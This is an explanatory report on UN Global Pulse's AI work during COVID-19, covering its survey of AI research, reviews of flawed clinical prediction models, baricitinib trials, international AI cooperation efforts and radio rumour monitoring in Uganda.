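# UN Global Pulse's AI work during the COVID-19 pandemic

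## Global Pulse and its survey of AI research on COVID-19

UN Global Pulse is the data and innovation lab of the United Nations Secretary-General. It develops digital tools with UN agencies, national governments, universities and companies, and it advises the UN on using data and artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly. UN Global Pulse says it started in 2009 and has served as the Secretary-General's Innovation Lab since 2022.

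Early in 2020, Global Pulse had offices in New York, Jakarta and Kampala, and it added a fourth in Finland that year. Governments, foundations and companies funded it entirely through voluntary contributions. UN Global Pulse's *Annual Report 2020* (2023) acknowledges that the lab lacked experience of crisis work. At the Secretary-General's request, the lab nevertheless formed a Crisis Insights Team, which applied data analysis and AI to COVID-19.

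The lab is still operating in 2026, and its remit now also includes behavioural science and strategic foresight. *Scaling What Matters* (2026), UN Global Pulse's annual report for 2025, reports 23 projects and 49 project partners.

Most AI research on COVID-19 used machine learning, in which a computer program learns patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules. Another common term is "infodemic", which the World Health Organization (WHO) uses for an excess of information, true and false, that makes reliable guidance hard to find.

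### How the five researchers chose their papers

One of Global Pulse's first contributions to the pandemic response was a survey of AI research on COVID-19. Five researchers posted the first version in March 2020, the month the WHO declared a pandemic. Joseph Bullock, Katherine Hoffmann Pham, Cynthia Sin Nga Lam and Miguel Luengo-Oroz were at Global Pulse in New York, and Alexandra Luccioni was at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. The Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published the final version that November.

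Bullock, Luccioni and colleagues (2020) began *Mapping the Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Applications against COVID-19* by manually searching Google Scholar and preprint servers, where scientists post papers before peer review. They also ran an automated search of CORD-19, an open collection of coronavirus papers from publishers, preprint servers and the WHO. They focused on manuscripts released between 1 January and 10 April 2020, and screened these for quality, originality and clarity.

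They also had to decide what counted as AI. They included neural networks and decision trees, along with some Bayesian statistics that many people would not call machine learning. They excluded simple linear regression and acknowledged that drawing the line took judgement. The rule excluded most epidemic modelling of the period, which used classical equations.

An automated search of CORD-19 found over 30,000 coronavirus papers posted between 1 January and 1 August 2020. More than 1,000 of them had "machine learning", "artificial intelligence", "deep learning" or "neural network" in the title or abstract. Publication began to rise steeply around mid-March, less than four weeks before the survey's cutoff date.

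### One example from each scale

Bullock and colleagues sorted the research by scale, into studies of molecules, patients and whole societies. They took the idea from Luengo-Oroz's earlier work on reconstructing living organisms digitally, from genes upwards.

At the molecular scale, researchers were using AI to predict the shapes of the virus's proteins, search for drugs and vaccine targets, and improve laboratory tests. The example that later mattered most is baricitinib, an arthritis drug that Richardson and colleagues picked out early in 2020 using a biomedical knowledge graph. Such a graph is a network of drugs, proteins, diseases and similar items, linked by known relations, such as a drug blocking a protein or a gene promoting a disease. Software can collect these links by scanning the abstracts of published papers for sentences of the right form. In this case, the links connected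 the virus's route into human cells with an enzyme called AAK1, which baricitinib blocks. Doctors already prescribed the drug because it blocks two other enzymes involved in inflammation, JAK1 and JAK2, so the graph provided a second, antiviral reason to try it.

At the clinical scale, most of the research dealt with medical images. Shan and colleagues wanted software to outline the infected regions in CT scans of the lungs, so that radiologists could see what percentage of the lung was infected. Outlining by hand is slow, and training a neural network to do it normally requires many scans that have already been outlined. They therefore trained a first model on a small batch of hand-labelled scans and used it to generate outlines for new ones. Radiologists corrected these outlines, and the corrected scans were added to the training data. Each new scan took over 30 minutes of human work at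 first, but under 5 minutes once the model had trained on 200 annotated examples.

For the societal scale, a study by Dandekar and Barbastathis shows how machine learning can sit inside an older model instead of replacing it. The standard epidemic model divides a population of N people into those still susceptible (S), those infectious (I) and those recovered (R). The number of infectious people changes at the rate

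dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

where β measures how readily an infectious person passes on the virus and γ how quickly people recover. Quarantine takes infectious people out of circulation, so in its simplest form it adds another outflow:

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI − Q(t)I

Q(t) is the "quarantine strength" at time t. A modeller would ordinarily have to guess a formula for it, but Dandekar and Barbastathis used a neural network to estimate the whole curve from the daily figures reported in Wuhan. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow if β is larger than γ + Q(t) and shrink if it is smaller, so the curve gives an estimate of when quarantine caused infections to start falling. However, the method would also attribute to quarantine the effects of any other changes over the same weeks, such as people starting to wear masks or hospitals changing how they counted cases. Bullock and colleagues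 pointed out that the method depends heavily on the available data and does not distinguish between people with and without symptoms.

Researchers applied the same epidemic equations to the infodemic. Cinelli and colleagues gathered eight million posts and comments from Twitter, Instagram, YouTube, Reddit and Gab and treated each user who started posting about COVID-19 as a new infection. Material from reliable and less reliable sources spread in similar patterns, though users engaged less with the latter.

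### Very little was ready for use

Bullock and colleagues concluded that "very few of the reviewed systems have operational maturity at this stage". Operational maturity is how close a system is to working reliably in real use. They also wrote that their purpose was not to evaluate the techniques' impact or to recommend them. The two statements are consistent only if the first is read as the five researchers' overall impression after reading many papers. They did not grade each system's maturity.

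The impression was justified, though. Most of the imaging papers used small, poorly balanced datasets, tested their models in flawed ways and included no plan for integrating the software into hospital routines. Methods that used phones or recorded coughs were too new to evaluate. Three candidate vaccines whose makers reported some use of machine learning had been approved for clinical evaluation, but the companies published too little for outsiders to tell what machine learning had contributed. The main exceptions were commercial imaging tools, some of which regulators had certified and hospitals were already using.

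In August 2020 the same five researchers published a short follow-up paper, *Considerations, Good Practices, Risks and Pitfalls in Developing AI Solutions Against COVID-19* (Luccioni, Bullock and colleagues, 2020). They put the number of relevant papers in the original survey at over 300 and examined the obstacles to using the research at each of the three scales.

In drug discovery, the main obstacles were money and laboratory access. A computer can rank millions of compounds cheaply, but somebody has to synthesise and test them, and groups outside a larger research infrastructure often could not. The groups that moved fastest in early 2020 had their software and knowledge graphs running before the virus appeared. In epidemic forecasting, the problem was the data, because countries tested and counted differently, and a model trained in one place might fail in another with different customs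 and age structure. The infodemic studies drew mostly on online sources in English and other widely spoken languages, so they missed channels such as radio.

The paper closes with six groups of questions for anyone planning such a system. They include whether anyone has compared the model with a traditional method, whether people who know the field helped to define the problem, and whether there is a plan for getting the output to decision-makers. The researchers also advised against building systems that go from raw data to decision without human involvement, because knowledge of the disease was changing too quickly for full validation.

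On the clinical scale, the follow-up is more hopeful than the survey. Luccioni and colleagues wrote that some imaging approaches were "now fully operational" and had institutional approval as triage tools or as aids to radiologists. They cited little evidence for this: the CT study by Shan and colleagues for the radiologists' aid, and a general 2018 paper on prognostic modelling, which predates COVID-19, for the triage tool. They also named predicting patient outcomes from medical records and blood tests as one of the most promising clinical uses of AI, and called such approaches transparent and practicable.

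### What systematic reviews found in the clinical models

Two large reviews can be used to test these judgements, at least the clinical ones. The first is closely comparable because its search ended on 7 April 2020, three days before the survey's cutoff. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, screened 4,909 titles and found 51 studies describing 66 models: 47 for diagnosis (34 of them using medical images), 16 for predicting patients' outcomes, and 3 for identifying people at risk in the general population. Two reviewers independently extracted data from each study, and the team assessed the studies with PROBAST, a standard tool for identifying flaws that can make a prediction model look better than it is.

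Wynants and colleagues rated all 66 models at high or unclear risk of bias. Many of the reported scores were very high. The usual measure is the C index, which is roughly the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the condition above a random patient who doesn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Reported values for diagnostic models ranged from 0.65 to more than 0.99. Wynants and colleagues thought these figures were probably optimistic, partly because control patients were unrepresentative and models were fitted too closely to tiny samples. They recommended none of the models for use in practice.

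Several of the survey's examples are in that set. Feng and colleagues developed a triage model, which Bullock and colleagues cited for its list of informative blood markers, using data from 132 patients, 26 of whom had the outcome being predicted. They tested it on 32 more patients, and it scored 0.94. Gozes and colleagues, whose imaging work the survey also cited, reported 0.996 for a CT model, but the infected patients in their test came from China and the healthy controls from the United States. A model could do well on that test by detecting differences between the two countries' scanners. The CT system by Shan and colleagues also received a high-risk rating. They trained it on 249 people and tested it on 300, all with confirmed COVID-19, and its outlines overlapped well with those drawn by humans (91.6%, where 100% is a perfect match). That result is evidence of how well the system measures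 the disease in people known to have it, but it doesn't show whether the system can diagnose COVID-19. The rating has little bearing on the separate claim that the system saves radiologists time.

The second review, *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020), covered papers up to 3 October 2020, which makes these problems harder to attribute to haste in the first weeks. It looked only at research using chest X-rays and CT scans. The reviewers found 2,212 papers, kept 319 after reading the full texts, and then excluded most of those because they did not document their methods well enough to assess. Of the deep-learning papers they rejected, 61% did not properly explain how the researchers had chosen their final model.

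That left 61 papers. (The count was 62 when the review appeared in the journal Nature Machine Intelligence in 2021, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Machine learning for Covid-19 diagnosis promising but still too flawed*.) None described a model of potential clinical use. Fifty-four had a high risk of bias in at least one respect, and 47 reported tests only on data from the same source as the training data. Many of the problems came from public image collections. Anyone could contribute to them, so researchers could not confirm which patients had COVID-19. Some researchers also took their uninfected controls from a set of children's X-rays, and a model trained on those images can score very well by telling children from adults rather than detecting COVID-19. One paper mistakenly described its test data as independent when the test collection contained the training images.

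I think the survey's assessment of maturity was right for clinical AI and, if anything, too lenient. Bullock and colleagues identified the main flaws in the imaging work six months before Roberts and colleagues counted them. The follow-up's enthusiastic assessment of outcome prediction has held up less well. A later version of the review by Wynants and colleagues covered 145 models. According to *Predicting COVID-19 mortality with electronic medical records*, the review described all 50 models that predicted severity as poorly reported, highly biased and overly optimistic.

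The certified commercial tools are harder to judge. Hospitals used them, and neither review shows that they did harm, but certification and use don't establish that patients fared better. Showing that would call for a trial in working hospitals. Wynants and colleagues left out models of disease transmission and Roberts and colleagues looked only at scans, so the survey's judgement of epidemic forecasting rests on its own reading of the research.

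### Baricitinib in trials

Drug discovery has a much better test, because doctors gave baricitinib to thousands of randomly chosen patients. *Baricitinib in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* (Abani, Abbas and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest trial, which included 8,156 hospital patients. The trial was open-label, meaning that patients and doctors knew who was getting the drug. *Antivirals in COVID-19*, a review of treatments, reports that baricitinib reduced deaths within 28 days by 13%, improved the chance of discharge and lowered the risk of needing a ventilator.

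The smaller trials had less consistent results. *Efficacy and safety of baricitinib in hospitalized adults*, which reports a further trial, summarizes three of them. In ACTT-2, patients who took baricitinib with the antiviral remdesivir recovered faster than patients on remdesivir alone. ACTT-4 compared baricitinib with the steroid dexamethasone, each added to remdesivir, and found no difference in survival without a ventilator, though dexamethasone had more side effects. COV-BARRIER, which the manufacturer sponsored, did not meet its main goal of slowing the disease, but significantly fewer patients on baricitinib had died by day 28.

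Meta-analyses of the trials appear to disagree. *Efficacy and safety of baricitinib for the treatment of hospitalized adults* found quicker recovery but no significant difference in deaths at 14 days. It pooled only 3,010 patients, so it can't have included RECOVERY, and its mortality estimate (an odds ratio of 0.23, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 1.84) was too imprecise to rule out either a large benefit or real harm. *Baricitinib statistically significantly reduced COVID-19-related mortality* deliberately excluded RECOVERY because its open-label design could introduce bias, and still found fewer deaths across five blinded, placebo-controlled trials. Taken together, the evidence favours a modest reduction in deaths. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the drug for certain hospitalised adults with COVID-19 in May 2022.

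It is less clear how much credit AI deserves for this. The knowledge graph identified baricitinib because the drug blocks AAK1, which might keep the virus out of cells. The trials measured recovery and death, and a drug that reduces inflammation could improve both outcomes without affecting AAK1. The prediction may therefore have been right for a wrong or irrelevant reason. The projects in the survey also proposed many candidates. Hu and colleagues selected 10 drugs from 4,895, and Hofmarcher and colleagues ranked 30,000 compounds from a library of almost 900 million. One success among so many candidates is weak evidence of how often the methods work. It does show that a computer search can bring a useful drug to doctors' attention within weeks, and that the trials then take far longer than the search.

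### What the cut-off and the preprints cost

UN Global Pulse called the survey the first comprehensive mapping of AI applications against COVID-19 and counted over 100 publications that had referred to it. But Bullock and colleagues warned in a footnote that it would not be comprehensive by the time it was published. The final version gives the size of the literature up to August, but the selection still concentrates on papers released by 10 April. By their own figures, the survey covered some 300 papers, while the number naming an AI method had passed 1,000. The gap was surely larger by the time the journal published the survey, seven months after the cut-off. Readers in November got a good picture of what AI researchers had tried first, but learned much less about which of those early attempts had worked on new patients.

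The researchers could not avoid relying on preprints in April 2020. They marked each one with a symbol, told readers that its rigour still needed checking, and suggested that the flood of hurried papers might itself count as an infodemic. But the symbol did not distinguish a careful study from one with 26 cases. Wynants and colleagues, who worked in the same weeks and drew heavily on the same preprint servers, could tell readers what was wrong with each model because they extracted sample sizes and test designs from every paper and scored them. They also covered a far narrower field. Doing the same for 300 papers on subjects from protein folding to hate speech would have required a team much larger than five, and probably a different tool for each scale.

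## The call for international cooperation on AI

On 22 May 2020, six weeks after the survey's cut-off date, *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a short opinion article, "Artificial intelligence cooperation to support the global response to COVID-19". Four of its twelve authors had also written the survey: Luengo-Oroz, Hoffmann Pham, Bullock and Luccioni. The other eight came from Global Pulse and three UN agencies (UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union and the WHO). According to a note, the views were the authors' own and not those of their organisations.

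The survey had found very few systems ready for use. In the comment, Luengo-Oroz and colleagues asked what it would take to get working tools to more countries.

### The four proposals

The call for cooperation began with data. Machine learning needs many examples, and a single hospital has few early in an epidemic, so pooling records is an obvious step. However, data sharing was badly fragmented. Hospitals, laboratories and health ministries held most of the records, and they would have had to agree on formats and access.

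One of the comment's examples is an existing international system, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources. It picked up a report of the pneumonia cluster in Wuhan at 3:14 UTC on 31 December 2019, late morning local time. The network scans public sources such as news articles, so nobody has to release patient records, but it can only find outbreaks that somebody has already written about.

The second proposal was to share trained models. A trained model contains the numerical settings that a program has learned from its data, so a hospital that receives one can skip the training. Few groups were sharing theirs, and Luengo-Oroz and colleagues listed several reasons. Some models need more computing power than the recipient has, and poor documentation can leave outsiders unsure what input a model needs. Shared models also have to be validated on new patients. A model may reveal information about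 the people in its training data, and its owners may want to protect their intellectual property. The research groups and companies that built the models would have had to do most of this work for the benefit of others.

Tools also need adapting to local conditions. The comment's example is a system for reading chest X-rays, which needs different training where tuberculosis and HIV are common. Tuberculosis also damages the lungs, and HIV makes other lung infections more likely, so a model trained on few such cases could mistake them for COVID-19. Local hospitals would have to supply and label the new scans, and they would need funding for this work. Language tools and epidemic models have a similar problem. Global Pulse later had to adapt epidemic models to refugee camps.

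Finally, Luengo-Oroz and colleagues wanted people to check that uses of AI respected human rights. Much of the responsibility for this falls on the governments and agencies that deploy the systems, and in spring 2020 they were under great pressure to act quickly.

### What GPAI's reviewers found

A review from later that year gives some idea of how far projects had got with each proposal. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), a voluntary initiative launched in June 2020, brings together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. For the review, its pandemic subgroup hired The Future Society to catalogue AI projects against COVID-19 and pick out promising ones. The analysts started in early October and had to report in early December.

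By 23 November the analysts had listed 93 initiatives from 20 countries and regions and sorted them by the survey's three scales. Sixty were societal. They set aside nine policy and governance documents and scored the other 84 from 1 to 5, first for relevance and then for availability, adoption and feasibility. They shortlisted the 30 highest scorers, then added six more with high scores to fill gaps in coverage, making 36. The shortlist included BenevolentAI's knowledge graph, which had pointed to baricitinib, and the COVID Symptom Study, an app that over four million people had downloaded to report on their health. It also included several tools for reading lung scans.

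A place on the shortlist is weak evidence that a tool worked. The analysts considered whether projects met their own goals but did not require an independent test of accuracy. They judged credibility partly by a team's seniority, partners, budget and awards. One of the 36, a platform called CAIAC, was a joint project of The Future Society itself. GPAI acknowledged that the catalogue favoured well-known projects and those with material in languages the team could read, and warned against treating it as a ranking.

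In interviews, project leaders described the available data as incomplete and quickly outdated, and many said there was still no single entry point for pandemic information. That was about six months after the comment, so the fragmentation had evidently continued.

The projects that GPAI praised for openness shared some things, but mostly not their trained models. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the protein structures that its AlphaFold system had predicted. The makers of icolung, a Belgian tool for CT scans, let doctors use it for free in exchange for uploading scans, which the company used to improve its software. The team behind IDentif.AI, which searches for drug combinations, promised not to patent any it found.

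Local adaptation had barely begun. The scan-reading tools relied heavily on data from American and European patients, and GPAI warned that rolling them out too quickly could lead to biased diagnoses. A Cambridge project came closest to what the comment had asked for. It was developing a tool to distinguish COVID-19 from respiratory diseases already common in sub-Saharan Africa, using only symptoms and other basic patient information. Retraining a tool is also not enough if hospitals doubt its usefulness. The developers of a Mexican scan-reading tool could not convince local hospitals that it would reduce doctors' workload.

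The human rights proposal fared worst. The analysts had planned to score projects on data access and legal compliance, and on their fit with the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. They dropped both criteria because the projects were too new or had published too little, so they did not assess even the most promising projects of 2020 on either one. One of those projects, the contact-tracing app COVI from Luccioni's institute, Mila, estimated each user's risk of infection from symptoms and past encounters. It needed more sensitive data than most such apps collect, and GPAI reported that fewer people accepted it as a result.

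GPAI recommended a global framework for governing health data and a central portal with a catalogue of AI models. Its next steps were much smaller. According to GPAI's *Pandemic resilience*, the subgroup turned the catalogue into a "living repository", invited proposals until 18 June 2021 and planned to evaluate one to three of the best initiatives.

The repository led to one case of shared modelling. GPAI's *Pandemic Resilience* (2023) describes an ensemble, which combines several epidemic models instead of relying on one. The project recruited the modellers through the repository, and *Pandemic Resilience* explains how they used AI to calibrate the models consistently across places. *Artificial Intelligence for Global Health*, from CEIMIA, the Montreal centre that supports GPAI's work, announced a first pilot in a sub-Saharan African country. This shared modelling is close to what Luengo-Oroz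 and colleagues had in mind, but *Pandemic Resilience* is dated December 2023, seven months after the WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency over.

### CLAIRE's volunteers

Some researchers had started cooperating before the comment appeared. On 20 March 2020 CLAIRE, a network of European AI laboratories, called for volunteers. *The CLAIRE COVID-19 initiative* (Bontempi, Chavarriaga and colleagues, 2021) reports that 150 had signed up by the end of the month. CLAIRE offered eleven topics, and seven attracted a leader and enough volunteers. Scan analysis was the most popular with 47 volunteers, while epidemiology drew 10 and robotics 5.

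Within two months, the bioinformatics group had combined existing data on proteins, genes, drugs and the virus's interactions with human cells into one network, which other researchers could use to look for existing drugs worth trying. Volunteers had also compiled a catalogue of 129 datasets, funding calls and other resources, and drafted reviews of scan analysis and robotics. The scheduling group was working with a hospital in Genoa on staff rotas and operating room use. Bontempi and colleagues don't report that any hospital had put a resulting tool into routine use, or that patients had benefited.

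Doctors and public health officials were too busy with the pandemic to help define the problems, so the volunteers had to guess what was needed and consult the experts later. The fastest teams worked close to what they already knew. Inconsistent data made it hard to build large datasets, and many hospitals lacked the computers and software to run advanced AI. Coordinating up to 47 people remotely also took a lot of effort, and many teams fell back on familiar colleagues and simple tools.

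Bontempi and colleagues made seven recommendations. The most practical is for hospitals and AI researchers to set up lasting collaborations in normal times, because a crisis is a bad time to start one. They also called for open licences, common standards, and a very large European centre for AI, though the experience of 150 volunteers is weak evidence for an investment of that size.

### Errors, privacy and ownership

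There is a good argument that groups in 2020 were right not to share their models. Given the flaws Wynants and colleagues had found, free sharing could have spread biased models to more hospitals, much as public image collections had already spread unreliable data among research groups.

But keeping a bad model private prevents other people from finding its faults. An outside group that has the model can test it on its own patients' data, even if the published paper is too vague to assess. CLAIRE's imaging group planned to do this on a large scale by running the main public models on the main public datasets, with help from CINECA, an Italian supercomputing centre. Sharing unvalidated models for testing therefore seems right. Before using a model on patients, however, hospitals need to validate it locally, and many did not have the time or money to do so in 2020.

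Privacy law is a harder constraint. Project leaders told GPAI that countries had different rules and that it was often unclear how thoroughly they had to anonymize patient data. Developers of scan-reading tools said that the US Food and Drug Administration had to approve new datasets before they could retrain their software, and that approval could take a month. Some European teams worried about losing out to competitors in countries with weaker privacy rules, such as China.

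GPAI suggested sending the algorithm to the data. A hospital runs an outside program on its own records and returns only the result, so the records never leave the hospital. This approach removes much of the privacy problem, but it works only if the hospital has adequate computers and stores its records in a form the program can read. CLAIRE's volunteers had found that hospitals often lacked both.

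It also does nothing about commercial interests. Interviews confirmed that some project leaders had held back details of their methods for fear that others would copy or patent them. Governments could make openness a condition of public funding, but neither the comment nor GPAI's analysts could impose that condition.

### Binding rules and the Pandemic Agreement

The comment had no budget or mandate and could not bind anyone. Its direct influence also looks small. Bontempi and colleagues cited it for the general point that AI researchers had much to offer, while GPAI's analysts took their framework mainly from the survey and its follow-up. In its defence, the most a comment can do is persuade people who have money and authority. Governments, which have both, have been negotiating binding rules on a narrower kind of sharing for years.

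Scientists voluntarily shared virus samples and genetic sequences widely during COVID-19. The Global Health Centre's *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025) pointed out that no international rule required governments to share them. The World Health Assembly, where the WHO's member states make decisions, adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 partly to fill this gap.

None of the 35 articles in the WHO (2025) text mentions AI or trained models, but several provisions are relevant to the comment's first proposal. Under Article 6, countries must "endeavour" to strengthen their health information systems, including by using international data standards where appropriate. Article 9 commits them to promoting the rapid sharing of research results and to setting policies on the conditions attached to public research grants for pandemic-related health products. These conditions might cover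 licensing and access to technology, which could matter for diagnostic software, although countries have wide discretion over what the conditions are.

The firmest commitments are in Article 12, which sets up a system for sharing samples and sequences of dangerous pathogens in return for a share of the benefits. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO as they produced them, with at least 10% donated. The article doesn't list models trained on shared sequences among the benefits, though they arguably are one.

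Governments left the details of this system to an annex, which they still disagree about. According to the Global Health Centre's *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2026), about 100 low- and middle-income countries want benefit sharing to be mandatory. They worry that they will share data and then be among the last to get vaccines, as many were during COVID-19.

The dispute is also about who controls the data. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares two proposals that negotiators discussed in July. The Africa Group wants countries to keep control of their samples and raw data, and to give access through a WHO-coordinated network of national and regional institutions. Like GPAI's visiting algorithms, this avoids moving all the data to a central store. The European Union would rather connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules. It has argued that requiring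 full contracts for every user from the earliest stage of research could slow the science and drive users to other sources. Both sides accept legally binding contracts and digital identifiers that trace a sequence to its original sample, but they had not agreed on whether users must register or may download raw data.

In May 2026 the Assembly gave the negotiators another year. After two weeks of talks in November, the Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Member states aim to finish in time for the Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and the agreement takes effect 30 days after the sixtieth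 ratification.

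## Monitoring radio and social media for pandemic rumours

According to the survey, infodemic research had mostly overlooked radio. Pulse Lab Kampala, Global Pulse's office in Uganda, had already built software that searches FM broadcasts for a chosen topic, and in 2020 the lab started using it to find discussion of COVID-19.

Public health workers collect and analyse public conversation to learn what people ask, believe and fear, a practice they call social listening. Social listening picks up misinformation, which people spread by mistake, and disinformation, which they spread on purpose.

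Monitoring only social media would have left out most Ugandans. *Using Machine Learning to Analyse Radio Content in Uganda* (Quinn and Hidalgo-Sanchis, 2017) reports that in the 2014 census, 55% of households named radio as their main source of information and only 7% named the internet. More recently, *Ugandans Want Free Media That Helps Hold Government Accountable* (Muyobya, 2026) reported that 77% of Ugandans get news from radio at least a few times a week and 23% from social media, based on survey results from the polling network Afrobarometer.

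Radio also carries listeners' opinions, because phone-in shows are popular and most people can get to a phone. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Humanitarian Applications in Somali* (2018) cites UN surveys showing that these shows took the place of social media where internet access was poor.

Rumours move between radio and social media. On 31 May 2021, a well-known journalist on Liberty FM, in the western city of Hoima, told listeners he had seen claims on social media that vaccinated people would die within two years. A 27-year-old listener vowed never to get vaccinated, according to the Daily Monitor's *Uganda's Covid-19 battle hit by 'misinformation pandemic'* (2021).

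### How the radio tool worked

In the prototype that Quinn and Hidalgo-Sanchis described, the lab received broadcasts in Kampala and the northern city of Gulu using small, cheap Raspberry Pi computers connected to FM antennas. A first program deleted music and all other sounds except speech.

The next step was automatic speech recognition, software that turns recorded speech into text. The lab developed it with Stellenbosch University in South Africa for Luganda, Acholi and Ugandan English. Luganda and Acholi are low-resource languages, with too little text or recorded speech available to train good language software. *Improved low-resource Somali speech recognition by semi-supervised acoustic and language model training* (2019) lists just 9.6 hours of transcribed Luganda radio.

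The prototype had a vocabulary of 34,415 Luganda words and recognised about 50% of words correctly. For Acholi, it had a vocabulary of 14,381 words and recognised about 60%. It did better on newsreaders, who speak clearly, than on callers, who were a large part of the reason for monitoring radio but speak quickly over bad phone lines.

A recogniser this poor can still be useful for finding topics, because people repeat keywords. Suppose it catches each mention of a keyword half the time, independently of the other mentions. It would then miss a discussion with four mentions only (1/2)⁴ of the time, or about 6%. But it misses every mention of a keyword that isn't in its vocabulary.

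The third program searched the text using three lists of keywords. For healthcare, words on the first list, such as the Luganda for "doctor" or "medicine", were enough to select a passage. Vaguer words on the second list, such as *obulamu* (health or life), counted as supporting evidence. The program rejected any passage containing a phrase from the third list, such as *okulya obulamu*, which literally means "eating life" but refers to enjoying oneself. It ranked the remaining passages by how many keywords they matched.

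Analysts then listened to the original audio. They discarded clips where the software had transcribed a word incorrectly or the speaker had used it in an unrelated sense, such as "a flood of accusations" in a search for natural disasters. They translated the relevant clips literally into English and recorded the topic and the type of speaker.

The software let a small team cover many stations, but analysts still did most of the filtering. By 2017 they had checked 80,166 matches and found about 96% of them irrelevant. Over 18,000 of the matches came from advertisements, which passed the music filter because they contain speech.

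### 35 weeks in Uganda

By August 2020 the lab had found people on Ugandan radio recommending herbs and witchcraft as cures, and a rumour that Uganda was manufacturing a vaccine, according to the WHO's *Immunizing the public against misinformation* (2020).

The best record of the later work is the UN Uganda Multi Partner Trust Fund's *Final Narrative Report* on a project funded by Norway. Pulse Lab Kampala extracted rumours and misconceptions from 26 FM stations for 35 weeks, from July 2021, during Uganda's delta wave, to February 2022. All 26 stations broadcast in Luganda and could be received in Kampala, so the monitoring covered central Uganda and would have missed a station like the one in Hoima.

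The lab sent its findings to a social listening committee led by the Ministry of Health, whose members included the WHO, UNICEF and the Red Cross. The committee also collected rumours from text messages, a telephone hotline, automated voice calls, social media and individual contributors. Radio supplied about 25% of each week's submissions on average.

Radio supplied more of the rumours than the 17% or so expected from an even split among six sources, which is reasonable evidence that the tool kept producing material the committee could use. This doesn't show how many of the rumours from radio the other sources had missed, or how many people believed them.

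The lab had planned to provide a live dashboard but switched to the committee's existing template for weekly written reports. UN Global Pulse lists among its lessons that its partners preferred text to "high-tech online dashboards". I think the switch was a good decision, because officials who have to draft a radio announcement need to know what people are saying and why, and they can learn more about that from a translated quotation than from a chart of keyword counts.

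### Extending the work across Africa

On 4 May 2021, the WHO (2021) and Global Pulse announced a much larger project to analyse public radio across Africa. They planned to add more than 100 stations within months and build a custom dashboard for health officials and fact-checkers, according to *New social listening radio tool to aid in COVID-19 infodemic response*, published by the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC). Global Pulse does not give the number of stations in its summary of the completed work.

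Global Pulse also belonged to the Africa Infodemic Response Alliance, a network of UN agencies, public health bodies and other organisations that the WHO launched in December 2020. *Social Listening in Eastern and Southern Africa* (Sommariva, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the alliance's partners sorted their findings under four headings: the cause of the disease, its characteristics, treatments and interventions. Using the same headings let agencies with different tools compare their results.

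For social media, Global Pulse used a commercial monitoring tool. Such tools usually include sentiment analysis, which labels each post as positive or negative. The built-in version did not work well enough for discussions of the WHO, so Global Pulse trained a custom classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort text into categories. A general tool could, for example, mistake a post quoting the WHO on rising deaths for criticism of the organisation because it contains many negative words.

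The WHO's *COVID-19 Infodemic Trends in the African Region* (2022) is an example of the alliance's reports. The issue of 10 January 2022 covered a week of social media in 14 countries, which were divided into English and French groups and did not include Uganda. It warned that omicron might stall vaccination.

UN Global Pulse found similar concerns on the radio, where discussion followed the rise of omicron, and talk about vaccines and blood clots differed between countries according to which vaccine each had adopted. Rare clots were a real side effect of some COVID-19 vaccines and not others, so this difference suggests that the tool was detecting local concerns and not just repeating international news. The omicron result shows only that the tool could detect a very big story, since omicron was in the news everywhere.

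An earlier project offers better evidence that radio can give advance warning. In August 2016 the Kampala tool found rumours of cholera in refugee settlements two days before the government announced an outbreak. But that is a single case, and a later attempt to track malaria was mostly inconclusive. The lab had to search for the word for fever because Luganda has no specific word for malaria, and it found few relevant discussions.

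### "Clover", "covet" and the rumours nobody heard

Some of the speech recognition tools in the Africa project did not have "COVID" in their vocabulary and transcribed it as similar-sounding words, including "clover" and "covet". Searching for those words as well would find more mentions of COVID, but it would also return some irrelevant clips.

The problem in Uganda was harder to work around because speakers on the radio kept using the names of new vaccines, variants and local remedies, and the lab could not update the recogniser during the 35 weeks. The UN Uganda Multi Partner Trust Fund said retraining it would need more money. The entire project had a budget of $18,758, which also covered coordination between UN agencies.

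This is a serious weakness in a rumour detector because new rumours tend to be about new things, so the words the software cannot recognise are often the most important. It could still detect a discussion of an unfamiliar remedy if the speakers also used words like "vaccine" or "fever", but they might not.

Analysts who listen to a recording can easily notice that the transcript says "clover" instead of "COVID", but they won't notice discussions that the keyword search never selected. To find those, somebody has to listen to ordinary broadcasts and compare them with the software's results. Pulse Lab Kampala did this once before the pandemic, for a campaign song by the charity Save the Children. The song played 34 times on two stations during the test, and the software detected 23 of those plays with no false alarms. Detecting a song is much easier than finding rumours, because a song sounds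 the same each time. The accounts of the pandemic work give no similar figure for rumours, so the share that the tool missed is unknown.

More transcribed speech would have helped, but it is scarce for most African languages. Some vary widely by region, and those with mainly oral traditions have little writing for software to learn from. A separate group at Makerere University in Kampala worked on this shortage. Mukiibi's *COVID-19 Radio ASR* describes a Luganda speech recogniser for pandemic radio and an openly released collection of 155 hours of radio speech.

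Social media figures can be very large without meaning much. UN Global Pulse counted more than 16 billion shares and views of COVID-19 information in 47 African countries between November 2020 and March 2021, according to Development Diaries' *Africa Gets Fresh Response to Health Misinformation*. The total combines true and false information, and people who viewed it didn't necessarily believe it.

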